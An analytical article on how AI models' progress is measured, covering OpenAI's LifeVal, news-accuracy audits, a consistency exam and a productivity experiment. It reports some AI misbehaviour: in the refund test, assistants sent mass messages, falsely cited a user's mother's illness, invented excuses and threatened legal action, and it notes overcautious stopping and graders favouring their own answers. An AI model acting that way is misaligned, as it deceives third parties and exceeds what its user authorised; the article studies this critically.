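OpenAI did check the tasks for faults. Each task went through at least three rounds of human review. A model also attempted the task, and a second model sorted its failures by whether the problem lay in the rubric, the request, the simulation or the first model itself. People then decided whether to accept the suggested corrections. Because this model-based check starts from failures, it is better at finding points that models unfairly lost than points they got but didn't deserve.

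At least some of the missing points reflect a real weakness. Yang and colleagues looked at rubric items that depended on a personal fact available in only one kind of source. The model they tested met 55.8% of these items when the fact was in the writer's notes, 47.8% when it was in ChatGPT's memories and 33.3% when it was in a past conversation. When they moved facts from the notes into past conversations, the share met fell from 55.8% to 41.5%.

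The model often searched the conversations for keywords. In the nanny example, it might search for "childcare" and miss a complaint about late meetings on Thursdays. Yang and colleagues also checked the items that drew on past conversations and that the model met on every attempt. For each of these, the model could have found the fact elsewhere or guessed it from a conversation's title. LifeVal can therefore still measure a lot of improvement in how models use personal history, even if they can't earn some of its other points.

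Astra may have lost points by being cautious. It left a required action undone, or reported that it couldn't find or verify something, more often than earlier models did. Yang and colleagues connect this with Astra being OpenAI's "most aligned model yet". Some parents would prefer an assistant that stops before paying a kindergarten's deposit, but it would lose points for stopping if the rubric requires the payment.

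Progress may also have slowed for a while. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra made significant gains in coding but performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports an improvement in computer use. Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. LifeVal's score doesn't take speed into account, though a person waiting for a doctor's appointment or a train ticket might value it more than another point or two.

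In 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks in an earlier version of OSWorld, compared with 72.36% for people. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 75.0% on a revised version, according to Yang and colleagues. The revision and changes in harness make the exact gain uncertain, but such a large rise suggests that the agents of late 2024 would have struggled with many of LifeVal's tasks.

### A test made by the company being tested

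OpenAI has access to people's real ChatGPT histories, which outside researchers can't easily get. Most tests of whether an assistant remembers its user rely on invented people. Real histories are longer and messier, and the person who wrote them can judge whether the answer suits their life. Using real histories is also a good reason not to publish the tasks, and keeping the tasks secret reduces the risk that models will be trained on them.

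But PyTorchKR notes that OpenAI spent the past year using LifeVal to track its models and decide what to improve. If models score badly at comparing kindergartens, the company can collect more examples of that task. That would help families looking for a kindergarten, but, as with the business cases, the score could overstate progress on tasks that the test leaves out.

A company also chooses which results to publicize. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the organizers' standard harness and 99.9% in another harness. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

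GPT-5.6 graded its own answers, and model judges sometimes favour their own work, even with a rubric. If GPT-5.6 gave itself 2 points too many, its real score would be 78.0%. The last two gains would then be about 0.6 and 2.6 points instead of 2.5 and 0.6, so progress would no longer appear to slow steadily.

OpenAI compared the grader, GPT-5.6, with people, but only on answers from GPT-5.5. Seventeen people graded one attempt at each of 30 tasks. Their scores averaged 83.6% and GPT-5.6's averaged 84.2%, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets. With only 30 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93, which is still good agreement. The people used the same rubrics as GPT-5.6, so the comparison shows that GPT-5.6 can apply a rubric but doesn't test whether the rubrics are right. It also can't show whether GPT-5.6 favours its own answers, since none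 were included. The 30 tasks were probably easier than average, because GPT-5.5 scored only 77.4% on the full test.

Outsiders can repeat OpenAI's survey, because the paper includes the question and the method for averaging the answers. They can also recalculate the gains from the chart data, or build a similar test from the paper's description. But they can't rerun the tasks, inspect the rubrics or find out how Claude and Gemini would do on them. The announcement left out three OpenAI models that were already available: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI could extend the comparison to two years by running o1 or GPT-4o on the same tasks, though these models might need a different harness.

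### Reasoning effort and cost

All five scores in the main chart use a reasoning effort that OpenAI calls xhigh. The two newest models also have a higher setting, max.

| Model | Score at xhigh | Score at max | Estimated cost per attempt at max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 80.0% | 82.6% | $9.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6% | 82.5% | $20.04 |

Moving GPT-5.6 from xhigh to max raised its score by 2.6 points, about four times as much as switching from GPT-5.6 to Astra at xhigh. Astra at max scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 at xhigh, but at least three-quarters of that gain came from the setting. At max, the two models scored almost the same.

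Using the same reasoning-effort setting for both models is fairer, but it doesn't mean they do the same amount of work. Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* shows one drawing prompt run at every setting. At xhigh, Astra produced 6,766 tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol 8,033. Astra's output ranged from 1,906 tokens at low to 12,638 at max, which raised the cost of the drawing from about 10 cents to 63 cents.

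Waiting time varies just as widely. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on its index take an average of 3.6 minutes and cost an average of $1.42 at low effort, compared with 22.2 minutes and $6.24 at max effort. Even a score reported with its effort setting leaves out time and cost, which a user would notice.

Buyers can instead compare models at a fixed budget. PyTorchKR calculates that Astra costs 1.9 to 2.4 times as much as GPT-5.6 on LifeVal at the same setting. For $10 an attempt, a user could run GPT-5.6 at max and expect a score of about 82.6%, but would have to run Astra at a lower setting. So at that budget, Astra, the newer model, brought no improvement on these tasks, even though WorkBench shows that the same money buys much more than it did in 2024.

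OpenAI also doesn't state on its chart which of the three versions of GPT-5.6 it tested. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol scored 59 on the firm's index at max effort, Terra 55 and Luna 51. Terra cost about half as much per task as Sol, and Luna about a fifth as much. A family that picked a different version from the one OpenAI tested could pay several times as much as it expected, or get worse results.

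The price of an attempt also leaves out the cost of failures. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends dividing the full cost of the work, including people's time for checking and redoing it, by the number of tasks done well enough. If half of GPT-5.6's attempts at max were good enough, each success would cost $19.30 before counting the user's time. LifeVal's published averages don't show the actual share.

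### Outside tests of personal assistants

Researchers outside OpenAI have found lower scores. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), from the company Mercor, tests models on everyday consumer tasks and keeps 400 cases hidden. When it came out in December 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score, 56.1%. GPT-5.2, released the same month, scored 49.3% on LifeVal, so OpenAI's models at the time had similar scores on the two tests. The tests use different tasks and scoring, so similar scores don't mean they are equally hard.

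*VibeLifeBench* (August 2026) is more recent and looks much harder. It tests whether an agent can keep a task going and take the initiative while circumstances change. The researchers tested seven models, running each task three times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.1 on shopping, its strongest subject, and 21.8 on organizing team events, its weakest. Travel and home renovation were also among the easier subjects, while renting a home and preparing for exams were among the hardest.

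A user who makes a single request, however long, tells the agent at the start what they want. An agent that has to take the initiative must also notice when something has changed and decide whether to act. If a nanny withdraws a week before starting, the parent needs an assistant that sees the email and looks for a replacement without being asked. A model could do well at the original search for a nanny and still fail at this.

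*VibeLifeBench* also reports scores that count only the worst of a model's three attempts at each task, and no model scored above 23.8 on that measure. An average can hide unreliability. A model that gets a task right 80% of the time would succeed in all three independent attempts only 51% of the time. Reliability matters because someone who needs a flat by the end of the month usually can't run the search three times and keep the best result.

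Even a reliable assistant can do harm if it pursues the wrong goal too hard. In *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. The assistants could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered their messages. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organizations about the user's mother's illness and falsely claimed that it explained the delay. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. Three assistants threatened court proceedings.

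A score for completed tasks could miss all of this. LifeVal's grader receives a record of what the model changed, but the only penalty Yang and colleagues describe is the score of zero for breaking into a simulated website. Unless the rubric covered privacy, a model might earn full marks for finding a nanny even if it told every applicant about the family's medical history. The refund test covers one situation and only recent models, so it can't show whether assistants have become better or worse at stopping when they should.

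## Mistakes on news questions and easy questions

A chatbot that only answers questions can also do harm if the user believes a false answer. Requests for information make up about a fifth of ChatGPT use. Two groups have repeatedly tested chatbots on questions about the news. One found that false answers nearly doubled in a year, while the other found that serious problems became less common over six months.

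### False claims about the news

*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two rounds of a regular audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. NewsGuard asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer. The ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, they stopped declining to answer, and the share of claims they debunked also rose.

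| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

Whether the fail rate rose or fell depends on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) for July 2025 included declined questions in its "fail rate". By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35% between the two Augusts. NewsGuard's press release (2025) instead counted only false claims and announced that the fail rate had doubled.

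During the year, developers had updated chatbots to respond to more prompts and had given them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Some of the questions that chatbots had earlier declined to answer were about sensitive subjects. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined to answer questions about the UK election of July 2024, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them.

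### More answers, more errors

An error rate can rise for this reason even when a chatbot gets better. Suppose a tester asks an old chatbot 100 questions. It declines to answer 40, gets 48 right and gets 12 wrong. Its successor answers all 100. The new chatbot makes 6 mistakes on the 60 questions that the old one attempted. On the other 40, which are harder, it gets 22 right and 18 wrong.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
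|---|---|---|
| Wrong, on the 60 questions the old one answered | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong, on the 40 questions the old one declined | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong in total | 12 | 24 |
| Right in total | 48 | 76 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 20% | 24% |

The new chatbot gives twice as many wrong answers as its predecessor, but half as many on the questions its predecessor attempted. Counting only answered questions doesn't make the comparison fair, because the new chatbot attempted harder questions.

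Whether a user is better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The new chatbot gives 28 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones, so it is better unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. The trade-off in NewsGuard's audit was much worse, with 14 more debunks and 17 more false answers per hundred questions. If a false answer does as much harm as a debunk does good, users in that audit would have been slightly better off with the chatbots of 2024.

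Answering more questions instead of declining them can't explain every chatbot's result, though. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, so it hadn't declined any questions. A year later it repeated false claims almost half the time. Because the average covers ten chatbots, Perplexity's increase accounts for more than a quarter of the 17-point rise. In August 2025, the chatbots' rates of repeating false claims ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40% (Euronews, 2025).

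The results also vary a lot from month to month. The average rate of false answers was 20% in July 2025 and 35% one month later, a rise nearly as large as the one reported for the whole year. The unrounded figures in The Decoder's report, such as 16.67% for Gemini, suggest that each chatbot got about 30 questions, so its rate could easily be 9 points too high or too low by chance. Each round uses claims that are spreading at the time, and some are harder to check than others.

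Later rounds don't show a clear trend. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots and 10 false claims. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May but gave no overall rate in its public summary.

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six popular chatbots in a different way, with 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. For example, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

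That is the same share as in NewsGuard's audit of July 2025, but the questions, chatbots and scoring differed. NPR gave no credit to answers that repeated a false story and expressed doubt later. Meta AI, for instance, attributed an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't confirm the figures.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, and the chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did. This comparison may matter more to users than any error rate, since they would usually use a search engine if they didn't ask a chatbot. Google objected that questions like these are rare, which is a fair reason not to apply the results to news questions in general.

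### The broadcasters' tests

The BBC asked more ordinary questions. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024, then again in May and June 2025 as part of a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists checked the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares the BBC's own results from the two rounds.

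| Share of answers with a significant problem | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Too little context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The fall in problems of any kind is too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

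The two rounds differed in more than the models. The BBC switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which may have hidden some improvement. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds.

The BBC and NewsGuard findings can both be right. The chatbots in the BBC's first round declined only about 3% of questions, so answering more could not have made their results much worse. The subjects also differ. Chatbots can draw on plenty of reliable coverage to answer a question about why two astronauts were stuck in space, whereas NewsGuard chooses subjects on which false stories are circulating.

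In the larger study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31% of answers, while 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. In late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

The 45% figure probably overstates how often answers have significant problems in everyday use. Every prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave it an extra way to fail. Journalists may also judge the use of their own work strictly, and the broadcasters were pressing for regulation at the time. Without Gemini, which had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, the average would have been about 34%.

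In a 2025 press release, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures the following summer. The broadcasters' comparison therefore covers six months rather than two years.

### The same question every day

Audits usually last a few days, but a chatbot's answer to the same question can change from one day to the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Some were simple factual questions, and others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

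Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented an old rule or figure as current. Several also gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK, which could mislead someone about what they are entitled to. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

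An unstable answer can look like progress or decline. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a benefit rule correctly on 80% of days, and that rate never changes. If an auditor asks once in 2024 and once in 2026, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 16% (0.8 × 0.2), and the chance of the reverse is the same. About a third of such questions would therefore seem to show a change. Over hundreds of questions these errors largely cancel out, but an audit of 10 or 20 questions needs to ask each one several times.

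Full Fact has also collected individual mistakes, such as Grok saying that a video of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv. These examples show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Guessing without knowing

Chatbots may answer when they are unsure because their training and testing reward it. The EBU report cites research from OpenAI that makes this argument. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a guess can only help. Suppose instead that each wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so it is worth making only if

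$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, using a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

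These are large differences between models released within months of each other, but the rate doesn't show how many false answers a user will get. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the other 20 instead of declining, it gives about 12 false answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and gives false answers to 20% of the other 60 also gives 12.

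### Questions that people find easy

A model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that need no special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team works at Google, and Google's models were among those tested.

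The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change, for example, the names or the picture. Four people tried each original with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team kept the question if at least three answered correctly. People typically took about a minute per question.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The people were right 91% of the time on the originals that the team kept, so the best models no longer make more mistakes than a person working quickly without tools. But people expect software to get easy things right every time, and by that standard the five models averaged 86%.

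### How the consistency score works

Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries picked at random would all be right. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance is the number of ways to pick four right answers divided by the number of ways to pick any four:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}} = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{15}$$

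| Right answers out of six | Chance that one try is right | Chance that four tries are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so it estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right. Suppose a model answers each question six times, getting three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times. It got 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its family score is 33%. The final score is the average over all 136 families.

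Much of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from small errors compounding, as they do when an agent takes ten steps in a row. If the errors were independent, the score would have fallen to 61%, but the five best models make most of their mistakes on a few questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest consistency score, at 92.4%. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 97.5% of questions right on all four tries. It therefore hardly ever changed its answer from right to wrong, and it lost points mainly on questions it got wrong every time. Users can learn to avoid tasks that always fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, is harder to work with because its failures are less predictable. It got 84% of questions right at least once in four tries but only 53% right all four times.

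Some of the failures may be due more to the question than to the models. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. People tried only the original questions, so nobody knows whether they would find that variant easy. Kelly and colleagues also didn't measure how consistent people are. Someone who got each question right 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only about one time in five.

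The score also treats declining to answer as a failure, which a count of false claims would ignore. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The penalty seems fair because these were harmless questions about everyday things.

### Mugs, arrows and keys

Most of the remaining mistakes involve pictures. A model judge sorted the wrong answers of all 18 models by cause and attributed 73% to errors in seeing. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly led to mistakes. Many wrong answers were nearly right, and more than half of the miscounts were off by one or had a single wrong element.

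The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of them include a picture. Questions with a picture got wrong answers at least about twice as often as those without. Someone who mostly types questions would therefore see fewer mistakes than you'd expect from the overall score, while someone who photographs forms or shelves might see more.

More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Trying a higher setting is therefore reasonable when a chatbot gets a total wrong, but if it miscounts the chairs in a photograph, counting them by hand is more likely to work.

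In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a familiar question, for example by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle. Wrong answers also usually contained no expression of doubt. In the cases the judge examined, doubt appeared in 39% of answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's.

### A test built from old models' failures

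The 18 models in the main comparison are all from 2026, but Kelly and colleagues also tested 11 earlier ones. The oldest is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, so the test covers less than a year. Some of the older models also helped choose the questions, which makes comparing them with newer ones unfair.

| Model | Helped to choose the questions | Right on one try | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
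| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 77.3% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 60.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | 97.8% | 92.4% |

The researchers tested each draft question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one model made a mistake. They later added two models to the panel for the variants. Filtering removed questions that were too easy to separate the models, but it also favored questions that the panel's models in particular get wrong.

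An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An old and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, so both get 90% right, and 20 of the questions they fail are the same. On an exam made up of the 100 questions the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 80%. An exam made up of the new model's failures would reverse those scores.

The real rule was milder, because a question stayed in if any model on the panel got it wrong even once. If all five models got a question right 90% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tries would be 88%, so the question would usually stay in. If they got it right 99% of the time, the chance would be only 18%. The exam therefore leaves out most of what models could already do reliably in early 2026. All the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions, and the panel's scores are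 probably lowered the most.

The choice of questions probably can't explain all of the improvement. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra was on the panel, and OpenAI released them eight weeks apart. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% on consistency at its highest setting, while GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% even though it ran one step below its highest. On LifeVal's household tasks, GPT-6 Astra had gained almost nothing over GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 Sol may share some weaknesses with GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, so part of the 29-point gain in consistency could come from the choice of questions.

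A fair two-year comparison would use questions chosen only by how easily people answer them, without trying them on any model first. Many would be too easy to separate the models of 2026, so the test would need to be much larger. It could then measure how often GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra fail at ordinary easy tasks, including those that models could already do when Google's researchers began writing their exam.

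## Whether better models make people better at the task

Most of the tests so far grade what a model produces by itself. At work, a person usually decides what to ask, reads the answer, changes it and sends it on, and each step can increase or reduce the benefit of a better model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested the whole process. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of thirteen models, assigned at random. People with newer models seem to have finished a little faster, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Their work was no better than that of people with weaker models.

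### Thirteen models and nine tasks

Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited most of the participants through Prolific, the survey site that also supplied raters for MIT's study of job tasks. Participants needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and about 90% of applicants failed the screening. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). The paper doesn't list all thirteen models or give their dates, but if those two were the oldest and newest, the comparison covers about 25 months.

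Each profession had three tasks, which took about 26 minutes each on average. In one, a data analyst gets the results of a trial of four checkout pages for an online grocer and has to recommend one in a short memo. Of 1,000 visitors who saw the old page, 12.5% bought something, compared with 14.2% of another 1,000 who saw a new one. A good analyst would point out that this gap of 1.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.5 points. In another task, a junior analyst's report on Greece contains figures that look as if a chatbot made them up, and a manager has to correct the report by checking it against two long documents from the International Monetary Fund.

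People with more than five years' experience in the field graded the work from 0 to 7. A grade of at least 2 earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned $30.

### Any model against none

Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, after adjusting for profession and task. A gain that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gain in speed is harder to interpret. Merali reports that base pay per minute, which excludes the bonus, rose by 81%. That percentage is relative to 69 cents a minute, the predicted pay for one particular profession and task. People without AI earned an average of 98 cents a minute, and people with AI earned 49 cents more, a rise of 50%.

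Pay per minute rose by 50%, but the typical person may not have worked much faster. The average time fell only from 26.7 minutes to 25.0, which could be chance. A few very fast workers can greatly raise average pay per minute without changing the average time much. Suppose four people each take 25 minutes to earn $15, which is 60 cents a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other three take 30. The average time falls by 5%, to 23.75 minutes, but average pay per minute rises by 88%, to $1.125. Much of the real gain may also come from a minority who worked very quickly, perhaps by handing in the model's answer almost unchanged.

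### A newer model against an older one

To measure progress, Merali fitted a line relating the logarithm of the time taken to the model's release date, counted in months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The logarithm fell by 0.0069 for each month. Over a year, that multiplies the time by

$$e^{-0.0069 \times 12} = 0.92$$

so a model released a year later is associated with 8% less time. Over two years the saving compounds to about 15%, which would cut a 25-minute task to just over 21 minutes. The p-value is about 0.04, so the result only just meets the usual threshold, and the 95% range for the two-year saving runs from about 1% to 27%.

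The calculation also includes the people who had no AI, about a third of the sample, and gives them a release date of month zero. The line therefore mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. An invented example with three groups of equal size shows the problem.

| Group | Month in the calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 25 minutes |
| Older model | 12 | 22 minutes |
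| Newer model | 24 | 22 minutes |

The best-fitting line through these results falls by 1.5 minutes a year, or about 6%, even though the newer model saves no more time than the older one.

In the real data, after adjusting for the task, people with AI took an average of 143 seconds less than people without it, a saving of about 9%. If every model saved the same 9%, with no progress from older to newer models, the example would still show a slope of between 4% and 5% a year, more than half of Merali's estimate. The exact share depends on the real models' dates.

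Merali doesn't report the obvious check, which is to fit the line again without the people who had no AI. The closest reported result covers only people with AI, but it uses training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of release date. Ten times as much compute is associated with about 6% less time, with a p-value of about 0.31. The data are compatible with effects from 16% less time to 6% more.

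The choice of measure matters because Merali registered a plan for the experiment in May 2025, and its public part names compute, not release date, as the main measure. (The paper cites a registration with a different number, so there may be another plan.) By that measure, the experiment found no clear effect of better models on speed. But with only about 24 people per model, it could easily have missed a saving of a few per cent.

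Merali's economic forecast depends heavily on these figures. It starts from the 81% gain and assumes that newer models cut task time by a further 8% a year for five years, which would make workers with AI 175% more productive than people without it (1.813/0.92⁵ − 1). Multiplying that gain by the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) and by labour's share of costs (57%) gives about 20% more productivity over ten years. Starting from the plain average of 50% instead lowers the forecast to about 14%. If newer models also save no extra time, it falls to under 6%.

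### Computing power, better methods and tools

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to greater computing power and 44% to better methods, such as improved training data. Training compute grew about sixfold a year during the period. That growth accounts for an estimated 0.048 of the 0.083 yearly reduction in the logarithm of time, and Merali attributes the remaining 0.035 to better methods.

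The split is close to a guess, because the effect of compute is so uncertain that it could account for all of the saving or none of it. The total also includes people who worked without AI, while the compute estimate doesn't, so part of the remainder may come from having any model at all. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods, so the compute estimate includes some of the effect of those methods.

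The paper also separates analytical tasks, such as the checkout memo, from tasks that need other tools or long documents, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet.

| | Analytical tasks | Tasks needing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in grade from any model | 0.82 points | 0.27 points |
| Gain in total pay per minute from any model | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Less time per year of release date | 10.7% | 4.8% |
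| The same, adjusted for people's background and skills | 10.5% | 9.6% |

Models helped more with the analytical tasks, although the difference in grades could be due to chance. The evidence that progress is slower on tasks that need tools is much weaker, because that gap nearly disappears after adjusting for differences between the participants.

The participants had only plain chat windows, so the model could suggest a timetable, but the person had to build it in the spreadsheet. Someone checking the report on Greece had to find the right pages and copy the figures over. Merali warns that the results may therefore understate what current models can do. A late-2026 agent could open the documents and fill in the spreadsheet itself, as the best agents do in WorkBench's simulated office. The experiment can't show how much time that would save.

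### Better answers and the same finished work

Merali also gave the analytical tasks to eleven of the models working alone, and experts graded 109 of their answers. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, but the grades of people using the models did not rise with compute.

| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
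| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' answers but seem to have made the strongest models' answers worse. This cost them money, because a typical answer from the strongest models would have earned the bonus if they had handed it in unchanged. If Merali is right, people who edit a model's answers may get little of the gain in quality that the MIT study found in models working alone.

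Better models may still help people somewhat. For people with AI, the estimated change per tenfold increase in compute is −0.03 points, but it could plausibly be as high as 0.27, about half the gain of the models alone. There is stronger evidence that people gained less than the models did, since the difference between the two estimates is about two and a half times its typical error. Only about 13 people used each model on these tasks, so the average for any one model could easily be a point too high or too low.

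Quality did improve in Merali's earlier experiment with 300 translators, where ten times as much compute raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and cut the time by about 12%. A better translation may be easier for translators to recognize than a better strategy memo is for managers, because translators can compare the translation with the original line by line.

The grades add to the doubts about the 8% figure. When Merali relates grades on analytical tasks to release dates, again placing the people without AI at month zero, quality appears to rise by 0.38 points a year. In the three-group example, the slope would be 0.41 points a year even if every model raised grades by the same 0.82 points. Nearly all the apparent progress in quality could therefore come from including the people without AI at month zero, and some of the apparent progress in speed probably does too.

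### Why people might waste a better answer

Merali suggests that people stop working on an answer once it seems good enough. In that case, a stronger model should save them time even if the finished work is no better. For people with AI, the effect of compute on time is too uncertain to support this or rule it out. The bonus gave people a reason to aim higher, but they had to guess what grade their work would get.

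Merali also suggests that people can improve an answer only if it is slightly better than their own work, and that they pull the best answers back towards their own level. This would explain both the gains with weak models and the losses with strong ones. For example, an analyst who thinks 14.2% obviously beats 12.5% might delete a model's correct warning that the difference could be luck.

Some people may have ignored the model, which could explain the average score with strong models but not with weak ones. Participants rated their use of the model at 3.59 out of 5 on average. If 60% of people with a strong model ignored it and scored 3.5, while the other 40% handed in an answer worth 5.5, the average would be 4.3, as in the experiment. But people with weak models also averaged about 4.3, although they would score about 3.5 whether they ignored the model or copied it.

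The experiment's rules may also have contributed. Merali writes that a grade of 0 or 1, which earned nothing, usually meant that a participant had ignored the instructions or that there was evidence of "bot usage". If participants suspected that AI-written work would count against them, they had a reason to rewrite even an excellent answer from the model. Participants may also have asked for help with only part of the task, whereas the models working alone were given the whole task.

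The website monitored how people used the models, so comparing the model's answers with the finished work could help separate these explanations. In a further experiment, researchers could tell half the participants to change the model's answer only if they can name a specific mistake in it.

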